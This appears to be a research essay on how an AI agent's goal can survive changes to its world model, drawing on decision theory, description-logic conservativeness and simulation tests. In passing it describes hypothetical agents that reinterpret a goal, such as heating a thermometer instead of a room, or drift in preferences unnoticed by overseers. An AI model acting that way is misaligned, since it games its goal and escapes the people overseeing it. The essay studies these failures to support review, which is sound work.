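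The spare-change robot crashed because its utility function accepted descriptions of the world in only one vocabulary. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that agents don't need such a function. He criticizes a view he calls "reductive utility", on which each possible world is an arrangement of some basic stuff and the utility function scores whole worlds. If an agent with this kind of utility function cares about beauty, the function must include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If physicists adopt a theory that replaces quarks with something else, the agent needs a new procedure.

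Demski prefers a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, utilities belong to events, which are things the agent can think of as true or false, such as "the door opens" or "the room is warm". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not". Each event E has a probability P(E) and a utility U(E), which is how good the agent expects things to be if E is true. For any other event A, the two must satisfy

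U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

In words, an event's utility is the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will push the door and the door will open, which has a utility of 1. It thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it will push and the door will stay shut, which has a utility of 0. The probability of pushing is then 0.5, and its utility is

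(1 · 0.3 + 0 · 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6.

The agent doesn't need to know what doors are made of to calculate this. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that there are no complete worlds, meaning events so detailed that nothing could be added to them. The agent can always divide an event further, so there need not be any set of fundamental states. When it discovers molecules, it gains new events about molecules and keeps the old ones. "The room is warm" can keep its utility, and the agent only has to learn which molecular events make a warm room likely.

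The formula restricts how the agent can value new details, but it doesn't determine the values. Suppose the agent learns that a pushed door that doesn't open may be either stuck (probability 0.15) or broken (0.05). If it gives "stuck" a utility of 0 and "broken" a utility of −2, a failed push has an average utility of −0.5, and the utility of pushing falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The agent could also keep the old average of 0, either by raising "stuck" to about 0.67 and leaving "broken" at −2, or by giving both outcomes a utility of 0. All three assignments satisfy the formula.

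A critical review posted under the essay agrees that the reductive view has a real problem with changes of ontology, but finds "only ... some hint of a solution at best" in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The reviewer says Demski would still have to explain what language the agent uses to express events and how observations change the utilities of those events, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer also thinks agents can keep their utility functions, because another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes of ontology without giving them up, though it has its own drawbacks.

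A simpler alternative from the same discussion is to define the utility function over everyday states and treat microphysics as a more detailed account of how those states change. Demski accepts this as one way to avoid assigning utilities to arrangements of quarks, but he doubts that any single everyday vocabulary captures human values, since people switch easily between several.

Both approaches keep the old concepts in use, which works well for warmth. They help less when an agent stops believing in one of its concepts. Suppose "the flask contains caloric" has a utility of 1 and "the flask contains no caloric" has a utility of 0. When the agent becomes certain that caloric doesn't exist, the first event has a probability of zero, so calculating that event's utility requires dividing by zero. Everything the agent still thinks possible is now part of the second event.

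The formula requires the utilities of that event's parts to average 0. If the agent is equally likely to compress the gas or let it expand, both actions could have a utility of 0, or either could have a utility of 1 and the other −1. The agent's preferences are coherent in every case, but they lead to different actions.

Like the diamond-making agent, an agent that is only almost certain there is no caloric can still act on a theory it has nearly abandoned. If it gives caloric a probability of 0.002 when it compresses the gas and 0.001 when it lets the gas expand, it will compress the gas.

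The theory Demski finally recommends is even looser. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way, as long as nobody can easily exploit them with a set of bets the agent is bound to lose. So an agent could shift its interest from caloric to entropy, to energy, or to nothing, and the theory gives it no reason to prefer one of these to the others.

### Conserving preferences as awareness grows

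Decision theorists have studied the related question of what should stay the same when people become aware of possibilities they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this, because it only rules possibilities out and can never raise a probability of zero.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) models a person who starts with a set of available acts and a set of possible consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, including the four old ones. If the person discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into two. For example, syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans, and the invention of sound recording gave people a new act.

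Karni and Vierø assume that people's rankings of the old consequences, and of gambles on them, stay the same. With some further assumptions about consistency, they prove that the new utility function can agree with the old one on every old consequence. They also prove that the relative probabilities of the old states don't change. If s and t are old states with positive probability, and a new consequence turns up, then

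P(s) / P(t) = P*(s) / P*(t),

where P is the old probability and P* is the new one. When a new act splits s and t, the same rule applies to the groups of states they split into.

Suppose a push opens the door with probability 0.6 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.4, and the agent then realizes that doors can break. If it gives "broken" a probability of 0.1, the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, to 0.54 and 0.36. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary updating, probability moves from the possibilities that the evidence rules out to those that remain, while here some of it moves from the old possibilities to the new ones.

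The theory also covers some revisions that contradict the earlier model. According to Newton's mechanics, light from a moving flashlight should travel faster than light from a stationary one. A Newtonian could describe light from the moving flashlight arriving at the usual speed, but would give this a probability of zero. To accept modern physics, the Newtonian first gives that outcome a positive probability and then rules out the old prediction. The door agent reaches the contradicting model the same way, by widening its model and then narrowing it, and neither step changes how the agent ranks the old outcomes.

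The theory doesn't determine how likely the new possibilities are. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't tell people which probabilities to start with either. That is a fair reply about probabilities, because later evidence can correct a bad guess. But the theory also leaves open the utility of a broken door, and the reply would not work there, because the agent won't learn how bad broken doors are just by seeing more of them.

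Conserving an agent's preferences achieves very little when its goal refers to something unreal. The agent can keep "a flask full of caloric" on its list of consequences, with its old utility, even after it assigns probability zero to every state in which it could get one. Its preferences are then unchanged, but they no longer affect what it does.

### Two stories with the same numbers

Philosophers including Richard Bradley have extended reverse Bayesianism from states to propositions in general. On Bradley's view, the old probabilities stay the same if the person only draws finer distinctions (a refinement), such as between humid and dry weather. If the person adds a possibility that excludes all the old ones (an expansion), such as mist for someone who had expected either cloud or sun, the old probabilities all shrink by the same factor.

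*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents two stories that challenge this view. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

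The table shows natural responses to both stories, supposing that the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2.

| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stories, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In one story, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6. In the other, heads and tails should stay equally likely, so the probability of a lion falls while the probability of heads does not. The stories have the same formal structure, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give the right answer in both.

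Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism fails in both stories. "The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" started with the same probability, so they would have to stay equal, which would give the other tenant zero probability of being the singer. Mahtani also tests a restricted rule, which preserves the ratio between two propositions only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. This rule works for the singer, but for the coin it lowers the probability of heads to 0.4, because heads and "lion" both exclude Stonehenge, so their ratio has to stay the same.

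Mahtani explains this by arguing that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you had visited Bob's small flat many times, you would be astonished to learn that another tenant lived there, but you would hardly be surprised if it were your first visit and the place looked like shared accommodation. You have these dispositions before you think of the other tenant, and they help determine how your probabilities should change, but a list of your conscious probabilities leaves them out.

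An agent's goal can raise the same problem. Suppose the landlord told an agent to save some hot water for the tenant, when Bob was the only tenant anyone knew of. "Bob has hot water" and "the tenant has hot water" had the same utility in every state the agent considered. When another tenant appears, the agent has to know which description the landlord cared about. The landlord may have a definite disposition toward one of them without ever having thought about it, but the old utility function doesn't record which one.

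The restricted rule comes from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, but they did not design it for cases like these. They agree that reverse Bayesianism is compelling under the assumptions its supporters make, but they deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. In their view, a person whose awareness grows replaces the old space of possibilities with an entirely new one. Even familiar propositions now relate differently to the others, so the beliefs that the discovery affects cannot be clearly separated from those it doesn't. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows.

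If they are right, designers can't solve the problem by telling the agent to change its preferences as little as possible, because what counts as a small change depends on how the designers match the old propositions to the new ones. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two stages, in which a person first revises what they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that theorists need an account of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. For a goal, this would mean settling what "the tenant" refers to before assigning any new utilities.

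In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate growing awareness, because people become better at telling possibilities apart and so every case is a kind of refinement. This may be right for beliefs, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty for goals. If a broken door was always part of a catch-all event, the agent still has to divide that event's single utility among the outcomes it can now tell apart.

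### Dropping a causal model altogether

The theory in *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) puts even fewer conditions on the new model. An agent's model is a set of equations that describe how some variables affect others, and the agent begins with probabilities for several such models. If it observes something that none of them can explain, it drops them all and adopts new beliefs, which may include any model that could have produced the observation. The old and new models have to use the same variables, but their equations can be completely different.

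In their example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, people will hunt the snakes, so he expects the bounty to give a utility of −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing. People breed cobras for the money instead, some of the snakes escape, and his utility is −5. His model doesn't account for the extra snakes, so he replaces it with one that includes breeding and cancels the bounty.

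The governor's goal survives because utility is one of the fixed variables. Halpern and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that the agent always observes its own utility, whatever else it can see. This makes the goal resemble AIXI's reward channel. The agent may be completely wrong about what causes its utility, but it never has to work out what its utility refers to. The theory therefore explains well how an agent can change its mind about means, but it assumes an answer to the question an ontological crisis raises, which is what the goal refers to.

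Another of their examples shows that an agent free to adopt any model can still keep a false one. Members of a tribe believe that the sun rises only because they perform a ritual each morning. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't, so they never skip it. Their model predicts every sunrise correctly, and they never see the evidence against it. An agent's goal affects what it tries and therefore what evidence it sees, so even the "best-supported" model depends partly on that goal.

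Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects it is missing something. It gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of revealing something its models can't explain, and it has a single number v* for how valuable such a revelation would be. The value of the action is then

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (its value according to the agent's present beliefs).

Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of overturning the agent's model and is otherwise worth 5. The experiment is worth 6.5 if v* is 20, but only 2.5 if v* is −20. An agent that expected a new model to leave its goal without a referent might choose a low v* and avoid experiments from which it could learn the truth. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet describe and that may not exist. In both theories, the number represents the agent's attitude to the unknown in general, so the agent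 can't use it to value a particular discovery once it has made one.

### Can any change of goal pass as reinterpretation?

If an agent may adopt any model and then decide what its goal refers to, almost any change of goal could pass as a reinterpretation. An agent told to keep a house warm might learn about molecular motion, decide that "warm" really meant a high thermometer reading, and hold a match to the thermometer. pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness warn that an AI that re-evaluates its preferences after an ontological crisis could start behaving in very unfriendly ways, and that people might not detect the change until something went wrong.

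Defenders can reply that the agent would judge any proposed reinterpretation by its present goal, so it has no reason to choose an easier one. This is convincing while the present goal still applies. If the agent can tell warm rooms from cold ones, it can see that the reinterpretation leaves the room cold. But an agent that wanted caloric can't use that goal to choose between energy and entropy, because the goal assigns no value to either.

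A better reply is that testing the model wouldn't prevent the mistake. The kinetic theory could pass a simulation test in both directions, and the agent could still attach its goal to the thermometer afterwards. Designers could test the reinterpreted goal instead. Arbital suggests that someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. Based on that idea, designers could list familiar situations, record how the old goal ranked them, and reject any reinterpretation that changes the ranking. The agent with the match would fail this test if the list included a cold room with a hot thermometer.

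This test would let the agent believe anything the evidence supports, which is an advantage over requiring simulation. However, it can't decide between interpretations of the goal that agree on every familiar example. A list of natural diamonds, for example, won't show whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The test can also preserve a mistake. A physician who believed in the four humours might have ranked a patient whose humours had been "balanced" by heavy bloodletting above one left to rest, and better medicine should change that ranking.

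Designers could make the agent stop and ask people whenever two reinterpretations of its goal fit all the familiar cases but lead to different actions. The spare-change robot's owner notices the problem because the robot stops working. An agent that always found some reinterpretation and carried on would give no such warning. People may not know the answer either, especially about copies and merged minds. The agent would also have to explain the choice in terms they understand, so it would still need to translate at least the relevant states from its new model into theirs.

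## Whether any simulation requirement guarantees that values are conserved

Asking people what a goal should now refer to is slow, and they may not know the answer. It would help if a test on the two models could certify some revisions as safe, so that nobody had to review them. For each simulation requirement, this raises two questions:

- Suppose the models meet the requirement, and the agent uses the resulting match to carry its utility function over. Does the new function always score states as the person who set the goal would want?
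- Suppose the models fail the requirement. Does it follow that no utility function on the new model would continue the old goal?

A goal can survive even when the simulation requirement isn't met. When the corridor turns out to have five cells, neither the old model nor the new one simulates the other, but the goal of standing at the corridor's right end survives.

It takes longer to settle whether meeting a simulation requirement protects a goal, partly because the word "conservative" suggests that it should. The term comes from logic, where conservativeness is a guarantee about what follows from a theory.

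### Conservative extensions

An extension of a theory keeps all of its statements and adds others, which may use new words. It is conservative if the additions have no new consequences in the old vocabulary. Engineers use this idea to maintain large ontologies, which are formal vocabularies together with statements about their terms, because an update to one part can change what follows about another. One medical ontology has more than 300,000 terms.

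*Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) gives an example about web services. In the original ontology, every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special kind of service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, and states that no integer is an array. This extension is conservative, because it has no new consequences for web services in general. The developer then adds that the special service also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. That extension is not conservative, because it rules out a special service whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which was possible before.

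A witness concept is a description that something could satisfy before the extension but not after it. An extension is conservative exactly when it has no witness concept. If "every C is a D" is a new consequence, then "a C that is not a D" is a witness concept. Conversely, if W is a witness concept, then "nothing is a W" is a new consequence.

Adding statements to a theory can only rule situations out, so an extension allows nothing that the old theory excluded. This is like having the old model simulate the new one. A conservative extension must also allow every situation the old theory did, as far as the old vocabulary can describe it, which is like having the new model simulate the old one. The two theories therefore agree on everything the old vocabulary can describe.

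*Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) surveys theorems that make this connection precise. In one standard language, the new theory has no consequences in the shared vocabulary that the old theory lacks exactly when, for every object in every situation the old theory allows, the new theory allows a situation containing a bisimilar object. The steps between objects here are relations such as "eats", instead of actions. In a simpler language, which has "some" but not "only" or "not", it is enough for the two objects to simulate each other, and each simulation may match an object to one with extra labels.

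Whether an extension is conservative can depend on the language. In one of the survey's examples, the old theory states that every human eats something. The new theory adds that every human eats some food, and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. It follows that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This consequence contains no new words, so the extension is not conservative in the richer language, but it is conservative in the simpler one, which can't express "only".

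Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, compare this definition with a stricter, language-independent one. The stricter definition requires that every situation the old theory allows can be made to fit the new theory just by choosing what the new words apply to. In an everyday version of their example, the old theory is that everyone has a boss and a mentor. The new theory adds that everyone has a boss who is an artist and a mentor who isn't. Someone whose only boss is also their only mentor fits the old theory but can't fit the new one, although the richer language above can't describe the difference.

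None of the three revised door models is a conservative extension of the old one. The narrowing model is an extension, but it isn't conservative, because it rules out a door that is open after a push, which the old model allowed. The widening and contradicting models aren't extensions, because they drop the statement that a push leaves the door open or stuck. Distinguishing doors stuck with rust from doors stuck with a bolt is conservative, as long as either is possible wherever a stuck door was possible before.

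A theory that corrects an earlier one is therefore not an extension of it, conservative or otherwise. Suppose the old theory states that carbon atoms have no parts, and the agent adds the discovery that every carbon atom has a nucleus as a part. Together, the two statements imply that there are no carbon atoms, so the agent would conclude that diamonds don't exist. To keep believing in carbon, it has to drop the old statement, and the new theory no longer contains the old one.

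Botoeva and colleagues discuss a more general relation, inseparability, which requires two theories to have the same consequences in a chosen vocabulary but doesn't require either to contain the other. They point out that people comparing successive versions of an ontology usually can't assume that one contains the other. The atomic and nuclear theories could be inseparable in a vocabulary of elements and bonds, but not in one that includes "part".

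### Errors that no later model can correct

Even if a simulation requirement protected goals, it would limit what the agent could learn. In earlier examples, an agent could not recover a deleted choice or remove a false possibility. A general proof of this limit, not taken from any of the works discussed here, uses only the fact that simulation carries over from one revision to the next.

Let M₀, M₁, …, Mₖ be the agent's successive models, and suppose each simulates the next. Let w be a sequence of actions and labels, such as "push, broken", that can really happen but that M₀ excludes.

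1. Simulation carries over, so M₀ simulates Mₖ.
2. If Mₖ allowed w, then M₀ could match it step by step, and would allow w too.
3. M₀ excludes w, so Mₖ also excludes it, however large k is.

Suppose M₀ allows w, although w can't really happen, and each model simulates the one before it. Then every later model Mₖ simulates M₀ and can match w, so it allows w too.

If the requirement applies in both directions, every later model allows exactly the same sequences as the first. An agent that started with the four-cell corridor could then never correct its mistake about where three moves to the right lead.

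The proof assumes exact matching and fixed labels. It also doesn't apply to an agent that may choose at each revision which model simulates the other, but, as the combined system showed, the requirement then excludes nothing.

Learning theorists have studied a similar restriction. A learner sees the members of an unknown set of numbers one at a time and, after each, guesses what the whole set is. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right set. Each guess by a "strongly monotone" learner must contain all its earlier ones.

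*Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference* (Doskoč and Kötzing, 2020) gives a collection of sets that no strongly monotone learner can learn in full. One set consists of all the even numbers. Each of the others consists of the even numbers up to some limit 2k, plus the odd number 2k + 1.

Suppose the learner sees 0, 2, 4 and so on. If it can learn the set of all even numbers, it must guess that set at some point. Suppose it then sees the rest of the finite set with limit 2k, ending with 2k + 1, where 2k is at least as high as any number it had seen before. It can never guess this finite set, because its guesses must now contain every even number. Without the restriction, it could succeed by guessing all the even numbers until an odd one appeared, then switching to the matching finite set.

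A looser rule lets the learner drop a number from its guess only if that number isn't in the true set. Learners that follow this rule can learn the example, but some other collections can be learned only by unrestricted learners. The rule would also be useless as a test of an agent's new model, because nobody could check whether the agent had followed it without already knowing the truth.

Letting guesses shrink but never grow is no better. Doskoč and Kötzing report an earlier result that, for a standard class of learning problems, learners restricted in this way can learn strictly less than strongly monotone learners.

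If an agent can drop a possibility only when the evidence contradicts its current model, it may be unable to correct a model that allows too much. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (Kötzing and Palenta, 2014) discusses a rule of this kind, under which a learner may only enlarge its guess while the guess fits the data. This rule also reduces what learners can learn in general. The learner sees only members of the set it is trying to learn, so if its guess is too large, nothing it sees will ever contradict it. An agent whose model records only what is possible has the same problem, because seeing a door survive a thousand pushes doesn't rule out that the next one will break it.

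### Swapping the colours

The strictest structural test requires the two models to be isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states. If passing any structural test guaranteed that a goal survived, passing this one would. The following counterexample uses de Blanc's four-cell corridor but is not his.

The programmers read a floor plan as showing the left half of the corridor in red and the right half in blue. The agent's sensor reports only the ends, so the agent never sees the colours. The goal is to stand in the red half, so cells 1 and 2 have a utility of 1 and cells 3 and 4 have a utility of 0. The programmers then discover that they misread the plan and the left half is blue. They give the agent a corrected model with the same cells, moves and sensor readings.

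The two models are isomorphic, and only one map between them fits. The left end of one must match the left end of the other because no other cell gives that reading, and the moves determine the rest. De Blanc's conditions therefore require φ to be this map, and his measure of mismatch is zero. But the pulled-back utility function still assigns 1 to the left half. This gives every cell the opposite of its correct score, so the agent goes and stands in the blue half.

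A better structural test wouldn't help. Suppose another owner has the same floor plan but wants the agent in the left half, whatever colour that half is. In the old model, this goal has the same utility function as the first one, because the left half and the red half are the same two cells. After the correction, the first owner's agent should move to the right half and the second owner's should stay on the left. Any procedure that uses only the old utility function and the structure of the two models gives both agents the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them.

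As with the tenant's hot water, the missing information is which description the owner cared about. Here, the perfect match between the agent's models also gives it false confidence.

Isomorphic models predict the same sensor readings, so the correction can't have come from the agent's own evidence. But agents can learn from sources that their models don't represent, and in this case the programmers intervened directly. The same thing can happen inside a larger revision. If the agent discovers a fifth cell at the same time as the programmers correct the colours, its evidence supports the new model, but the colours still can't be inferred from the structure.

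Botoeva and colleagues describe a test for the bridging statements that people write to connect two ontologies. A bridge passes if adding it and the other ontology to either ontology creates no new consequences in that ontology's own vocabulary. In the corridor, the correct bridge is "'red' in the old plan means 'red' in the new plan". It fails because, together with the two plans, it exposes the old plan's mistake by implying that the left half is both red and blue. The incorrect bridge, "'red' in the old plan means 'blue' in the new plan", passes because it produces no conflict. Having no bridge also passes, provided the old and new colour words are kept separate.

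### Options and hazards

Even if the meaning of the agent's goal is settled separately, so that every state has the correct score, a plain one-way simulation does not limit how much worse off the agent can be under its new model. This is because an extra step can be either a choice open to the agent or an event that may happen to it.

The table shows two revisions in which the new model keeps every old step and adds one. The score is the highest the agent can guarantee by acting on the closed door.

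| Old model | Extra step in the new model | Guaranteed score before | Guaranteed score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can only push, and the door always sticks (0) | It can also kick the door, which always opens it (1) | 0 | 1 |
| The agent can only push, and the door always opens (1) | A push may also break the door (−5) | 1 | −5 |

In both rows, the new model simulates the old one but not vice versa, yet the guaranteed score rises in the first row and falls in the second. If we reverse the revisions, only the old model simulates the new one. Removing the kick then lowers the guaranteed score from 1 to 0, and removing the risk of breakage raises it from −5 to 1.

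Computer scientists use a relation called covariant-contravariant simulation that treats the two sorts of step differently. In *Relating modal refinements, covariant-contravariant simulations and partial bisimulations*, Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues divide actions into those that the second system must match if the first can do them, those that the first must match if the second can do them, and those that each must match if the other can do them. The relation comes from work on specifications, where an implementation must provide whatever the specification requires and may do only what it allows.

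An agent's options belong in the first group and the environment's hazards in the second, so the new model must preserve every old option, and the old model must already contain every new hazard. One of the paper's examples compares three systems. If we call action a an option and action b a hazard, the relation puts the system with only the hazard at the bottom, the one with both in the middle and the one with only the option at the top, which matches an agent's usual preferences.

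Aceto and colleagues don't discuss utility, but a short argument extends their relation to it. Suppose that each state belongs either to the agent, which chooses the next step, or to the environment. (A push becomes two steps: the agent pushes, and then the environment determines the result.) Suppose also that partners belong to the same side and have the same score, and that every state has a next step. Let Vₙ(s) be the best final score that the agent can guarantee from state s after n more steps. If an old state p and a new state q are partners, then Vₙ(q) ≥ Vₙ(p):

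1. With no steps left, the two values are the scores of p and q, which are equal.
2. If the agent moves next, the new model can match its best old step. The match leads to a state that is at least as good, by the result for n − 1 steps.
3. If the environment moves next, the old model can match each of its new steps. Each new result is at least as good as its old match, so the worst new result is at least as good as the worst old one.

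The relation therefore guarantees that the agent's prospects get no worse. But requiring it before accepting a new model would lead to wishful thinking. An agent that believed doors never break would have to reject any evidence that they do, because the old model has no step to match the new hazard. It could also accept a false model that gave it extra options.

### Adding utility labels

Some repairs make a structural test stricter and others make it looser. Including the utilities in the labels makes it stricter, and seems like an obvious way to handle the colour swap, since the test then takes into account what the agent cares about.

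As the jammed door showed, though, somebody has to score the new states first, and that already requires the translation. Suppose the programmers score the corrected corridor properly, with 0 for the blue cells on the left and 1 for the red cells on the right. The left end is then labelled "left end, 1" in the old model and "left end, 0" in the new one, so neither model simulates the other and the test rejects the correct translation. If the programmers mistakenly leave each cell's score as it was, the models are bisimilar and the test accepts the wrong translation.

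A bisimulation with utility labels checks whether the same actions get the agent the same scores. If the old model was wrong about where the valuable things were, a faithful translation has to change which actions get them, so it fails this check. The labels are useful for showing that two models offer the same prospects, but they can't show that the scores are right.

The test does no better if it searches for scores that make the models match. In the corridor, the search has only one solution, which puts the agent in the blue half.

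### Restricting the test or allowing small errors

Loosening a structural test can't make it guarantee that values are conserved, because any revision that passes the exact test, including the colour swap, also passes every looser version. Loosening can only reduce the number of harmless revisions that fail.

The test can be loosened by applying it to only part of the model. Ghilardi and colleagues consider a developer who wants to protect a core vocabulary and doesn't mind changes elsewhere. Lutz and colleagues illustrate this with an ontology that covers a university's lectures and staff. The developer adds that every introductory lecture on theoretical computer science covers both automata theory and complexity theory, which are different subjects. This extension is conservative for the vocabulary of universities and their employees, but not for the vocabulary of lectures if the language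 can express counting, because such a lecture can no longer have just one subject.

An agent's designers could protect only what the old theory says in the vocabulary that the agent's goal uses. An agent that manages the university's staff could then accept the new information about lectures without any review, and an agent that makes diamonds could change its theory of what atoms are made of as long as the old statements about elements and bonds stayed the same. This seems better than protecting everything the old theory says.

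But agreement on all the old statements doesn't determine what the words apply to in new cases, so it wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A test restricted to confirmed observations has a similar gap, since the goal may concern situations those observations don't cover. Choosing the vocabulary also requires some knowledge of what might matter. If the old theory expressed the limit on carbon by saying that carbon atoms have no parts, a designer who left "part" out of the vocabulary would not hear about the discovery that carbon can be made from other elements.

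The other way to loosen the test is to allow small errors. Engineers want this for models with probabilities because an arbitrarily small change to a single probability can stop two states from being bisimilar, as *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains. In the most common approximate version, the probabilities of matching steps may differ by up to a tolerance ε.

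Errors within these tolerances add up over successive revisions, as the centimetres did in the falling stone example. Suppose a push opens the door with probability 0.6, the tolerance is 0.01, and each revision lowers the probability by 0.01. Every revision stays within the tolerance, but after 60 of them a push never opens the door.

If the designers compare each new model only with the one before, this drift leaves nothing protected in the long run. Comparing each model with the original prevents the drift, but it also prevents the agent from correcting any error larger than the tolerance. For example, the agent could never give the door less than a 0.59 chance of opening, even if it had rusted shut. Under exact matching, the agent could not correct any error at all.

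Spork and colleagues also study versions that group approximately matching states into classes, so that engineers can merge each class into a single state. In these versions, tolerances no longer simply add up, and two exactly bisimilar models can be treated differently. For several of the versions, deciding whether two models match is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large models.

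Small errors can also build up within a single comparison. Suppose that in the old model a push never damages the door, while in the new one each push has a 1% chance of breaking it. The models' predictions for a single push differ by only 0.01, but after 100 pushes the door has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of having broken in the new model. An agent can ignore the difference if it pushes the door once but not if it pushes it all day, so a sensible tolerance depends on what the goal will lead the agent to do.

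### A failed test as a reason for review

Ghilardi and colleagues write that the result of a non-conservative extension "may or may not be intended", and they leave the developer to decide whether the new ontology describes its subject correctly. Their method helps by finding a witness, such as the special web service that takes only integers and arrays. Whatever the developer decides, someone should also check the applications that relied on the old ontology.

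Designers could test an agent's models for simulation in the same way. The agent would adopt whatever model the evidence supported, and a failed test would produce a sequence of actions and labels that only one of the models allows. If only the new model allows "push, broken", a reviewer has to decide what a broken door is worth. If only the old model allows "push, open", the reviewer has to decide what the agent should do now that it can't reach its goal the way it expected.

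Some of these sequences would reveal problems the designers hadn't thought of. When the diamond-making agent learns nuclear physics, a test with chemical labels could show that helium can become carbon. A reviewer might then realize, before the agent started, that it could try to turn everything else into diamond. The utility function alone would not reveal this, since it scores diamonds exactly as before.

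An exact simulation test would produce a warning at almost every revision, so it would soon be of little use. If the models have complete probabilities, any change to a prediction makes them fail the test. Reviewers would need the agent to rank the differences, perhaps by whether they involve states with unusual scores, words that appear in the goal, or actions the agent now plans to take. Deciding which differences to rank highest takes some of the same judgement as deciding what the goal refers to.

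The witnesses may also be hard to find or read. For the richer language in Botoeva and colleagues' survey, deciding whether an extension is conservative can take time doubly exponential in the size of the ontologies, and the shortest witness can be triply exponential in length. Logicians constructed these worst cases on purpose, and many real differences will have witnesses as short as "push, broken". For some more expressive languages, though, Lutz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this in every case.

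A test used this way still doesn't flag the corrected floor plan, because it detects no difference between the models. Someone would notice the problem only by looking at the reason for the revision, which is that the programmers had the colours the wrong way round, and seeing that the goal mentions a colour. If the agent keeps a record of why each model replaced the last and of the original wording of its goal, a reviewer can make that connection in a few seconds.
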